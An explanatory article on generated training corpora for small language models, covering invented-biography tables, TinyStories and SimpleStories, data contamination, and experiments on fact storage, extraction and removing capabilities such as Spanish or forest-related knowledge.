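# Synthetic toy corpora for controlled studies of how data shapes language models

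## What a fully generated corpus is and why researchers train on one

A corpus is the text used to train a language model. Developers of large models take theirs mainly from the web, and nobody has a list of what is in it. Some researchers instead write a program, or prompt an existing language model, to produce all the training text for an experiment, and then train a small model on that text alone. This text is a *generated corpus*. The program, or the language model with its prompts, is the *generator*, and its record of which facts, rules and tendencies are in the corpus is the *ground truth*. The resulting toy models are far too limited to serve as assistants, but they let a researcher change one property of the text, such as how often a fact appears, train again, and see what difference the change makes.

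For an experiment, a record of the facts in a corpus matters more than who or what wrote the text, so machine-written text alone does not make a corpus of this kind. For example, the K2 Team, a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, produced roughly 10 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of synthetic training data for the openly released models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Much of that data reworks existing web pages, code and mathematics, and although the team publishes it, nobody could list the facts in it.

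### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Given "Mara Quill was born in", a model might put 60 percent on one town, 5 percent on another, and spread the remainder over the rest of its vocabulary. The model computes these probabilities from the text using a large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which set how strongly each unit of the network affects the units after it.

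*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how training sets a model's parameters. At each position in the training text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The *loss* at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. If Mara Quill's real birthplace got a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6 (in natural logarithms); at 9 in 10 it is 0.1. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and the process repeats on the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. The model learns facts only through this process. If the corpus gives Mara Quill's birthplace, parameters that make the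 town likely after her name have a lower loss than parameters that don't.

With a generated corpus, unlike web text, researchers can calculate exactly the lowest average loss a model can reach by guessing. Suppose the generator picks each person's birthplace from 100 equally likely towns, each a single token. No model can then average a loss below 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, on the birthplaces of people who weren't in its training data. A lower average on people in the corpus is a sign that the model has memorized some of their birthplaces.

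*Training from scratch* means starting from random parameters, so the experiment's corpus is the only data the model is trained on. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. Large models go through both, beginning with *web-scale pretraining*, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A toy model needs so little computation that researchers can train it many times. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) reports that training on its corpus of simple stories typically takes less than a day on one such chip.

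Researchers also fine-tune web-trained models on invented facts, which is often more convenient. But they then control only the new facts, not what the model has already learned, such as any associations between certain names and certain jobs, or between a style of writing and accuracy. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on synthetic symbols for this reason, "to avoid confounding effects from pretraining".

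A low loss on the training text shows only that the model can reproduce that text. To find out whether it can do more, researchers test it on *held-out* material, which is text or questions they kept out of training. One such test is *extraction*, in which the model answers a question about a fact that appeared in the training text only in another form, such as a biography.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction). In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) input only a person's full name, keep the network almost entirely frozen, and train a classifier to predict attributes such as the person's university or employer from the last layer's activations. If the classifier also works for people it wasn't trained on, the activations contain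 that information, which can be true even when the model answers the corresponding question wrongly. Training a probe takes thousands of examples with known correct answers, which the ground truth provides without extra labeling.

### The trouble with asking about Lincoln

Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a web-trained model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The model may have learned the fact from a biography and extracted it when asked, or the training text may have included the question with its answer, so that the model only had to reproduce a memorized string. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. Researchers call the second case *data contamination*, meaning that the training text contains the test questions.

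Allen-Zhu and Li argue that deleting the question from the corpus and retraining would leave variants of it behind, such as which city Lincoln *grew up* in, more complex versions in French, and ungrammatical versions written by web users. Researchers would have to anticipate all of these to filter them out.

Most filters look for shared wording, so they can't reliably catch rephrased test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for exact search in internet-sized text collections, splits a test question into overlapping 50-character strings and counts how many occur anywhere in the corpus. It labels the question clean if fewer than 20 percent of them occur and dirty if at least 80 percent do. A thoroughly rephrased question shares few such strings with the original and can pass as clean. The K2 Team searched for runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that its scan will not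 find a test item that someone paraphrased or translated. The team had the entire corpus to search, but *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, points out that outside researchers usually don't.

Comparing meaning instead of wording helps only partly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes another family of open models, uses a check that catches paraphrases and a judge that separates real contamination (a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method) from text that is only similar in style. The paper acknowledges that similarity of style can bias the check. A semantic filter may therefore still remove uncontaminated text, and no such filter is guaranteed to catch all contamination.

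Better search tools wouldn't fully remove the difficulty, because it isn't clear what they should search for. *Excess Separability* lists forms of contamination including the exact test item, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, and a later discussion of the test. In the Lincoln case, the source document is the biography, which the researcher wants the model to learn from. The web also contains many texts that fall between the biography and the exam question, such as fans' lists of Lincoln facts, quizzes about presidents, and schoolchildren's homework. Anyone who filters the training data has to decide which of these texts count as contamination, and the result of the experiment depends on that decision.

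Using invented people removes the need for this decision. Mara Quill has no biography outside the corpus, and the generator produced no quiz about her. If a model trained from scratch names her birthplace more often than it would by guessing, it learned the town from the generated sentences. However, a model trained only on biographies hasn't learned how to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore train on everyone's biographies, fine-tune on questions about half of the people, and test on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning teaches the model the question format without showing it any question about the people in the test, in any wording or language.

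### Templates, formal rules and prompted language models

How much of this certainty remains depends on the generator. The simplest kind fills *templates* from a table. Each row is a person, each column is an attribute, and a template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[name] was born in [town]". Allen-Zhu and Li wrote about fifty templates for each sentence of their invented biographies. The ground truth is complete because every fact in the text is an entry in the table, and the researcher can count how often each fact occurs and in which words. The researcher also controls the correlations between attributes. Real biographies contain many such correlations (people often work near where they studied), so a model can guess one attribute from another without having learned either. A program can remove these correlations by drawing the attributes independently, or add one back on purpose.

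Other generators use *formal rules*, rather than a table of facts, to determine which sequences can occur. A common form is the context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules that expand a starting symbol step by step into a string of tokens. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) builds its corpus from hidden "steps", which are analogous to ideas in natural language. Each step has its own grammar, so it produces a different string each time but with the same underlying structure. The generator records the identity of every step, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens with no steps marked and must infer them from recurring patterns.

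*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) stays closer to ordinary language, using short profiles made of a name, a job, a location and similar details. In addition to the grammar, rules determine which combinations are permissible, and when several rules apply, the one with the highest priority takes precedence. The paper uses "aligned" only to mean that a profile obeys these rules. Rules are even more useful to a researcher than a table, because the generator can classify strings it never produced. The drawback is that the corpus looks less like anything people write.

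*Prompted language models* have the opposite strengths. For TinyStories, Eldan and Li had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories in the vocabulary of a small child. Each prompt specified three random words from a list of about 1,500, plus a random selection of features such as a dialogue or a plot twist. One prompt included the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. The resulting story has a girl called Lily, a box of decorations in the attic and a roof that falls in. The required words and features are on record, but someone would have to read the story to record details such as Lily, the box and the roof.

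The same thing happens when the prompt contains a full set of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, Meta's language model, write biographies from their table. The table held six attributes for Nicole Kevin Pratt, but her biography also gave her a husband, three children and a job as a vice president. Llama sometimes left out attributes as well, so the researchers generated new versions until all six were there. Checking that a text contains the required facts is fairly easy, but it's much harder to check that nothing has been added. A language model trained on the web may well pass on the web's associations between, say, degrees and careers. The table is then an incomplete record of what the text contains.

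### A corpus of 1,000 invented people

The abstract of *Physics of Language Models*, a talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists amount, type, difficulty and format as examples of data properties to adjust. The small example here adjusts three properties of a template corpus to show what such control is useful for.

The table has 1,000 people with two attributes each, a birthplace and an occupation, which makes 2,000 facts. Each document states both attributes of one person in two sentences. The first property is *exposure*, the number of times a fact appears during training, which is 1, 10 or 100. The second is wording. Under *repetition*, the model gets the same text word for word each time, and under *rewording*, it gets the same facts in different words or sentence order. The third is *framing*, the context in which a statement appears. Half of the people appear only in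 documents that open with "The Register reports", and the other half only in documents that open with "The Gazette reports". The Gazette is an unreliable paper.

Three levels of exposure, two of wording and two of framing make 12 cells. The generator assigns people to cells at random, 83 to each. The remaining four people go one each to the four cells with a single exposure, adding only four documents.

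| Exposure | Cells | People per cell | People | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 84 | 336 | 336 |
| 10 | 4 | 83 | 332 | 3,320 |
| 100 | 4 | 83 | 332 | 33,200 |
| Total | 12 | | 1,000 | 36,856 |

Ten templates for each of the two sentences and two sentence orders give 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different documents per person, enough for 100 exposures without a repeat. The exposure counts hold only for a single pass through the corpus. Ten passes would turn one exposure into ten and add repetition to the reworded cells.

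Framing requires the corpus itself to give the Gazette a bad record. A model trained from scratch has no associations with the paper's name, and calling the paper "unreliable" in the text wouldn't help, because that word would be new to the model too. The generator therefore adds several hundred people on whom both papers report. The Register gives the same two facts about a person every time, while the Gazette draws new ones for each document. The original thousand people already account for 18,428 Gazette documents, all accurate, so the Gazette needs another 18,428 erratic ones to be wrong about half the time. The Register needs as many again to stay equally common, which doubles the corpus to 73,712 documents. The researcher can also fine-tune on questions about the extra people, with the Register's version as the correct answer, and keep all of the original thousand for the test.

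To learn how many exposures a fact needs, the researcher compares 1, 10 and 100 exposures within one wording condition and one framing. (A fact with more exposures also takes up a larger share of the corpus, and separating the two effects would take a second corpus.) To learn whether varied wording helps beyond the number of exposures, the researcher compares repeated and reworded documents at the same exposure count. Comparing 10 reworded documents with 100 identical ones is perhaps more interesting, because it tests whether variety can substitute for volume. To measure the effect of the source, the researcher compares the Register cells with the Gazette cells that have the same exposure and wording. Both papers report the thousand people accurately, so apart from chance, any gap in the answers comes from the paper's name and its record elsewhere. If the gap is smaller at 100 exposures than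 at 10, stating a fact more often makes up for a bad source.

At a single exposure, the wording comparison can't show an effect, because one document can't repeat or reword anything. The gap between the single-exposure cells still measures noise, because they differ only in label.

The results will also be noisy. A cell of 83 people yields 166 questions. If the model gets about half of them right, two cells have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and by more if a model that knows one fact about a person tends to know the other. A researcher can make the comparison sharper by generating a longer table of people, whereas with web text they would have to find more people with the right number of mentions. With 100,000 people instead of 1,000, the margin falls to about 1 point.

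## TinyStories and other corpora written by a language model

A table of 1,000 invented people gives exact counts, but the text generated from it has almost none of the variety of ordinary prose. TinyStories, the corpus of children's stories that Eldan and Li released in 2023, reads like real fiction, though rather repetitive, but the generator's record covers only a small part of what the stories contain.

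Eldan and Li wanted to know why small models wrote so badly. Models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words, even after extensive training on web text. English may be too complicated for a network of that size, or the web may cover so many subjects that a small network has little capacity left for grammar and plot. A corpus with ordinary grammar but very little breadth helps to test these explanations. If small models trained on it write well, the breadth of the web was at least part of the problem.

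### Three random words per story

Eldan and Li report that asking a language model for a simple story over and over produces very repetitive text, even at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. They instead put the randomness into the prompt, with the three random words and the random features. The words are always one verb, one noun and one adjective. If the list of 1,500 or so were split equally among the three, there would be 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, possible combinations. Few children's stories use "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" together, so GPT-3.5 can't simply repeat its most common plot. The random draw also spreads the stories over the whole vocabulary, including words that a language model would otherwise seldom use.

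A variant called TinyStories-Instruct puts instructions before each story so that a model trained on it learns to follow them. The instructions can include the required words, the features, a sentence that must appear, and a summary of one or two lines. Eldan and Li took the words and features from the original prompts, copied the sentence from the story, and had GPT-3.5 write the summary.

Each entry gets a random subset of the four instruction types, which makes it possible to test a model on new combinations. Eldan and Li built a version in which no entry has both a summary and a word list, trained a 33-million-parameter model on it, and then prompted the model with both. In their printed example, the summary describes a bus that envies a shiny new car and has an operation to go faster, and the words are "come", "road" and "sad". The model's story contains all three words, and the bus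 and the car end up as friends, but there is no operation. Eldan and Li count this as following both instructions, but it looks more like a partial success, and one example can't show how often the model follows both.

 

### Small models, with GPT-4 as the grader

Most of the models in the paper have between 1 million and 35 million parameters and between one and eight layers. A layer is one round of processing, in which the network combines information from different positions in the text. Eldan and Li compare these models' completions with those of GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one prompt, Alice asks her mother whether cows can fly. In the completion from a 28-million-parameter TinyStories model, the mother answers that they can't. In GPT-2 XL's, she supposes not, "but the cows are allowed to fly". But when the prompt is about which language people speak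 in France, GPT-2 XL gives the right answer, while the 28-million-parameter model answers English.

Depth mattered most for keeping track of who is who. A model with 21 million parameters but a single layer got some everyday facts right but failed every prompt that tested this. In one prompt, a girl called Jane introduced herself to Alice and Jack, and the model had Jack reply that he was Jane. Knowledge of facts depended more on *width*, the number of values the network holds for each token.

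Story completions have no single correct answer, so Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade them. They wrote about 50 story beginnings, many of which break off mid-sentence, and had each model complete every one ten times. GPT-4 received the text as a student's exercise, wrote a short assessment, and then gave marks out of ten. Average marks for some of the models are below.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
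|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.84 | 4.75 |
| TinyStories, width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 6.02 | 7.20 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

GPT-2 XL isn't in the graded comparison, so the claim that tiny models match or beat it rests on sample completions. The prompts also favor the TinyStories models, because they are all the kind of text that those models trained on and GPT-2 rarely saw. The result does show that a very small network can write coherent English if the subject matter is narrow enough, which was the paper's main question.

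The grades deserve some suspicion because GPT-4 wrote part of the corpus and may grade models higher for having picked up its habits. Individual grades can also be wrong. In one prompt, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, which then falls and leaves her stranded. A 28-million-parameter model had a park ranger lift her "off the ladder", and GPT-4 gave it 9 for consistency. The one-layer model had Lucy climb the ladder and rescue Lucy, and it got 7. Averaging over 500 completions reduces random errors but not a bias that affects every grade. The average grades rise steadily as the models' loss on unseen stories falls, which supports the method, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories too, so both measures may mostly reflect how well a model imitates its corpus.

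Eldan and Li also tested whether the models were copying their training data. They cut 100 training stories at about 40 percent of their length, had the models finish them, and compared the results with the original endings. Most of the generated endings shared few two-word sequences with the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li acknowledge that they can't measure subtler copying, in which a model keeps the outline of a plot and changes the details.

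Loss on held-out stories is harder to trust because some of them also appear in the training data. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) found that 15 percent of the entries in the TinyStories training set are duplicates. When he held out a random tenth of the stories, 27 percent of those held-out stories also appeared word for word in the part he trained on. That many identical stories are unlikely to have arisen by chance, given how many word combinations are possible, and an error in assembling the dataset seems more plausible. Removing the duplicates first would make TinyStories a better test of generalization.

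### Successors to TinyStories

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, report that 59 percent of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". Including random words in a story evidently doesn't stop a language model from opening it the same way. Their corpus, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. Each prompt sets a theme (such as betrayal), a topic (pirates), a style (noir) and a narrative feature (an unreliable narrator). Half of the prompts also specify a grammatical feature, and one third give the author a persona, such as a pedant. To vary the openings, the prompt specifies the part of speech and first letter of the first word. Each story is labeled with its settings, so a researcher can select, for example, all the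 tragic ones.

The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5 percent of stories. Finke and colleagues also trained models of 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, and their best one got higher marks from a GPT-based judge than the released model TinyStories-33M. (That model has 68 million parameters if one includes the table of values that represents each token, which its name leaves out.)

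It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better stories. The new models use a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens that Finke and colleagues fitted to SimpleStories, while TinyStories-33M uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Switching between the two vocabularies, with the same stories and architecture, changed the coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fitted a vocabulary to TinyStories for comparison.

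Another open question is whether small models benefit from the simple wording of TinyStories or from its narrow content. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes separating the two by simplifying the wording of existing texts while keeping their content.

By 2026, researchers were mostly using story corpora as material for other work. *Sessa* (2026) proposes a new network architecture and uses SimpleStories as its test on short texts. Sessa did worse than a standard transformer there, with a perplexity of 8.37 against 7.67. *Perplexity* is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss, so lower is better. The paper suggests that the new architecture's feedback mechanism is less necessary for such short texts, and stories of a couple of hundred words are indeed unlikely to reveal an advantage over long distances. *Stories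 in Space* (2026) uses 500 stories from each of five SimpleStories styles to study how an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, represents concepts such as emotions and genres.

Other groups have used the same approach for languages with less text available. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) trains compact Romanian models from scratch on short moral tales, citing TinyStories and textbook-style synthetic data as precedents, and then uses the trained models to generate more datasets. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) contains about 133,000 stories in 17 languages of India and its neighbors. It reports only 71,024 tokens for its 4,870 Manipuri stories, or about 15 per story, compared with more than 400 per story in every other language. Either the Manipuri stories are nearly empty or something went wrong in tokenization, and readers couldn't tell which from a list of the prompts.

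### What the generating model adds

Other stories also contain details that no prompt requested, like the box and the roof in Lily's story. One entry in TinyStories-Instruct lists the words "disagree", "network" and "beautiful", along with three features: dialogue, foreshadowing and a twist. In the story, two children disagree about a sandcastle and learn to compromise, ants build a network of tunnels, and the castle is still beautiful after the wind knocks it over. Prompts could also request a moral. This entry doesn't list one, but the story contains two, as well as a fact about ants.

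Some additions form a pattern across the whole corpus. Finke and colleagues found "a little girl named" in 16.5 percent of TinyStories entries and "a little boy named" in 5.8 percent, although the recipe of random words and features doesn't specify the main character's sex. Eldan and Li print two similar training stories, one of which was the closest match to a model's continuation of the other. In both, a boy and a girl are playing in the living room, the girl has a doll, and the boy annoys her with a noisy toy. If a model trained on TinyStories associated girls with dolls, a researcher couldn't find the reason in the prompts.

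The same goes for facts. Two of Eldan and Li's models correctly completed a sentence about the language spoken in France, while others completed it with "English" or "Spanish". Either the stories mention French or the two models guessed correctly, and only a search of the stories would show which. Finke and colleagues looked through TinyStories and found graphic violence, as well as stray characters that probably came from an encoding error.

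Such accidents have a measurable effect on the trained network. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each corpus. The weights of this type of network can be read as a table of about 10 million entries, each giving how strongly one token promotes another as the next token. For TinyStories, the strongest entry leads from the start of the text to "once", GPT-3.5's usual opening. Stray characters left by a formatting error account for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the unusually strong entries. A researcher who uses this model to study how networks represent language will therefore also be studying the effects of these accidents.

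More detailed prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. SimpleStories has its own repeated phrases, including "felt a spark of" in 3.7 percent of stories and "laughter filled the air" in 2.3 percent. Its labels record only what the prompt requested, so they may not describe what GPT-4o-mini wrote. Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read 200 finished stories and choose the original settings from the full lists. It recovered the topic 49 percent of the time, the theme 22.5 percent, the narrative feature 15.5 percent and the style 14.5 percent. These rates are all well above chance, and Finke and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. Some misses must come from near-synonyms, since the topics include both "hidden treasures" and "treasure hunts". Probes on all but the smallest of the trained models also recovered the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did, so the stories carry more of the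 requested style than a single reading detects. Even so, stories requested as "noir" may hardly differ from those requested as "suspenseful".

### Experiments that add their own label

Researchers who need an exact label on a story corpus can add one themselves. Two studies do this to test whether a developer could remove a dangerous capability from a model by confining it to a known part of the network. The simplest alternative is *data filtering*, or deleting the relevant texts before training. Filtering works only as well as the labels, which will always miss some of the relevant texts on the web.

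Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a 28-million-parameter model from scratch on a corpus based on TinyStories, with extra neurons added to some layers. They targeted all stories containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland" (or a plural), about 20 percent of the total. On selected tokens in these stories, they reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons so that the extra ones did most of it. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

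To simulate imperfect labeling, Cloud and colleagues left some of the forest stories unlabeled and treated them like any other story. With these incomplete labels, their method raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and the loss remained higher after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Their method also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text it was applied to.

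The method works even on stories nobody marked. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call *absorption*. Once the extra neurons help to predict text about forests, they also do so on unmarked forest stories. The prediction error on those stories is then already small, so the rest of the network has little to learn from them.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect more precisely by trying to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish. They had Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, translate TinyStories into Spanish, and trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions. They reserved about 3 percent of the units in each layer for Spanish, and text marked as Spanish could change only those units. For a quarter of the English text, they switched the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other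 text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

Shilov and colleagues knew the language of every story, so they could mix an exact share of the Spanish into the unmarked text. When they mixed in 20 percent, or 144 million tokens, the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, only about 0.7 percent of the unmarked Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure would be 100 percent by definition, since the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, the researchers' method gave a higher loss on English than filtering did.

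To convert a loss into a number of tokens, Shilov and colleagues had to train a series of ordinary models on known amounts of Spanish, which is practical only with small models and a small corpus. But Spanish is an unusually easy target because it shares few words with English. A story about a forest shares most of its words with a story about a garden, and dangerous biology shares a great deal with ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for the dangerous biology case. They then removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, where their method again gave a better trade-off than filtering.

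Parra's study changes the words of the stories instead of marking some of them. It investigates *brain alignment*, or how well a model's internal activations predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. Models trained on TinyStories gave better predictions than models trained on computer code on two of four brain datasets. One possible reason is that the words in the test sentences also appeared in TinyStories. Parra therefore replaced each content word in the corpus with the same invented word throughout, so "dog" might always become "blick". This preserves the grammar, the word frequencies and the patterns of which words occur together.

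Parra trained GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) from scratch on 500 million tokens of each version, with three random starting points. On one of the two datasets where English had an advantage, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.107 for the original stories and 0.115 for the invented words, a difference well within chance. Familiar word forms therefore don't seem necessary for the effect, although three runs per version are too few to show that the two are equivalent. When Parra shuffled the words within sentences, the correlation fell by only 0.004. The measure may therefore not depend on much of what the model learned about English, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

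## Invented biographies and when a memorized fact can be used

A table of invented people is more useful than a collection of stories for studying how models handle facts. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of invented people to test when a model can answer questions about facts it has memorized. They found that a model can recite a biography almost perfectly and still fail simple questions about it, depending largely on how the biographies are written.

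### 100,000 people with six attributes

The table has 100,000 people. A program gives each one a unique full name and then independently draws a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters. Since 13.7 percent of the companies have their headquarters in New York, a model that always answers "New York" will be right that often.

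Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute. One biography opens "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her childhood home (Princeton), university (MIT), major (communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and the city where she worked (Menlo Park). The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use a pronoun. With about 50 templates per sentence and 720 possible sentence orders, the program could generate roughly 11 trillion different biographies of Anya. The basic version of the corpus has only one biography per person, with the six sentences in the same order for everyone.

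The second version, written by Llama from the same table, reads more like a real biography and varies the order of the attributes. Neither version has to be plausible. For example, Johnathan Charles Wade is a successful insurance agent born in 2098. In Part 3.3 of the series, on how much knowledge a model of a given size can store, Allen-Zhu and Li use larger tables and have a later Llama model write each biography 40 times.

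Most of the experiments on the template version used a 124-million-parameter model with a slightly modernized GPT-2 design, trained from scratch. The length of training and the average length of a biography imply that each person appeared more than 500 times during training. The model was then fine-tuned on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested on the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the table exactly.

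### Near-perfect recitation, 9.7 percent correct answers

With one biography per person, the model memorized the corpus. Given a biography up to an attribute, it predicted that attribute's tokens with well over 99 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered nearly every question about them, but only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half.

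Even that 9.7 percent makes the model look slightly better than it was. The model was right about birth dates 33 percent of the time, and it could get some cities of work right by guessing New York. Those two attributes could account for almost 8 of the 9.7 points, which leaves very little for the birth city, university, major and employer.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested several ordinary explanations. Fine-tuning might have made the model forget the biographies, so they tried LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy improved only slightly. The model might have been too small or trained too briefly, but a model with 682 million parameters, trained with about 1,350 exposures to each person, also failed. They tried many fine-tuning settings as well.

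The result is very different if the questions are in the corpus from the start. In *mixed training*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on everyone's biographies together with the questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, or 77.7 percent with the Llama biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy during training and found that the model learned the facts about the first half of the people from the questions and only afterwards connected them with the biographies. They compare this to studying to pass the test. Each question contains the person's name and is followed immediately by the answer, so the model has to learn a direct link from the name to the fact. It then seems to apply the same kind of link to people for whom it has only a biography. Questions made up 80 percent of the training text, which is far from how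 developers usually train a large model, but Allen-Zhu and Li still recommend that developers move some of their question-and-answer data into pretraining.

### New wording, shuffling and full names

Rewriting the biographies works even better than adding questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tried three changes, alone and in combination. They wrote several biographies of each person using different templates, shuffled the six sentences, and replaced pronouns with the person's full name. They kept the fine-tuning procedure and the length of pretraining the same.

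| Biographies of each person | Correct answers on unseen people |
|---|---|
| One, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five, new wording, same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, shuffled each time | 70% |
| Five, new wording and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model sees each fact about equally often in all five rows. With five biographies, it sees each one 100 times instead of seeing a single biography 500 times. The jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent therefore comes from the variety of the texts.

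Shuffling the sentences helps more than rewording them, at least with five versions of each biography. But a single shuffle, where each person still has only one biography with its sentences shuffled separately for that person, lowers accuracy. One fact in six now comes right after the name, so if that position were enough, the model should answer about 17 percent of the questions correctly, but it answers only 4.4 percent. Accuracy seems to depend on the model seeing the same fact in several different positions.

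Using the full name in every sentence also raises accuracy, presumably because the name then stands next to each fact, but it doesn't fully replace shuffling the sentences. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li asked for two facts at once, using a corpus with five wordings and full names throughout but a fixed sentence order. The model gave the employer and then the city of work almost perfectly, but accuracy collapsed when the question asked for the city first. The employer had come before the city in every biography, and the model could evidently recall the city reliably only after stating the employer.

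### Where the model keeps Anya's employer

A model can lower its loss on a biography without linking the facts to the name. In the basic version, Anya's employer comes after her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date narrows the 100,000 people down to two or three on average, and a date with a birth city nearly always leaves one. A model could therefore learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from October 2, 1996 and Princeton alone. This would give as low a loss as learning where Anya works, but it wouldn't help the model answer a question that contains only her name.

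To test whether this happens, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the pretrained model whole biographies and probed for all six attributes just before each one appeared. When each person had one biography with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe identified the employer's first token about 2 percent of the time at the earlier positions and 99.5 percent of the time right before the employer. The model had stored the employer, but the probe could reliably read it only after the facts that came before it in the text.

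With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe reached nearly 100 percent for all six attributes at the first position, where the text so far contains the name but none of the facts. Because of the shuffling, Anya's employer sometimes comes before her birth date and sometimes after it, so the date is no longer a reliable clue, and only her name always comes first.

To see more directly how recalling one fact depends on another, Allen-Zhu and Li built a corpus in which the sentences came in fixed pairs. The birth date always preceded the birth city, the university preceded the major, and the employer preceded the city of work, but the three pairs could come in any order. The probe was much better at predicting the second fact in a pair once the model had read the first. More biographies of each person reduced this dependence but didn't remove it.

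The city of work is the hardest case, because the employer determines it completely, and the fine-tuned models do worst on it. This matters for real text, where attributes are usually correlated. If a corpus often mentions a scientist's university before her field, a model may associate the field with the university instead of with her.

The accuracy of the probe that receives only a person's name closely followed the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers across the different versions of the corpus. Because a probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, Allen-Zhu and Li also let the probe make small adjustments inside the network. This did not improve the probe that reads whole biographies, so if the links between names and facts were there, they were hard to detect.

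Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether left-to-right reading was to blame. They built a version of their model that works like BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and trained it for almost twice as many steps as the original. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. When one word of "Bellevue, WA" is hidden, the easiest clue is the other word, so the model learns that Bellevue goes with WA instead of learning who was born there. The month, day and year of a birth date don't predict one another, and many majors are single words, so the model had to use the name for those.

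### Some rewritten biographies help everyone

On the web, a few people have thousands of pages about them and most have hardly any. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this by adding 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people kept a single biography with its sentences shuffled once, and the fine-tuning questions were only about celebrities. The model's accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. With the Llama biographies, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

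Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the probes and found that the facts about the original people had also moved closer to their names, even though nothing in the corpus about these people had changed. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for everyone. Once it has to link facts to names for half of the population, it can store facts about the rest in the same way, which is apparently easier than keeping a separate method for them.

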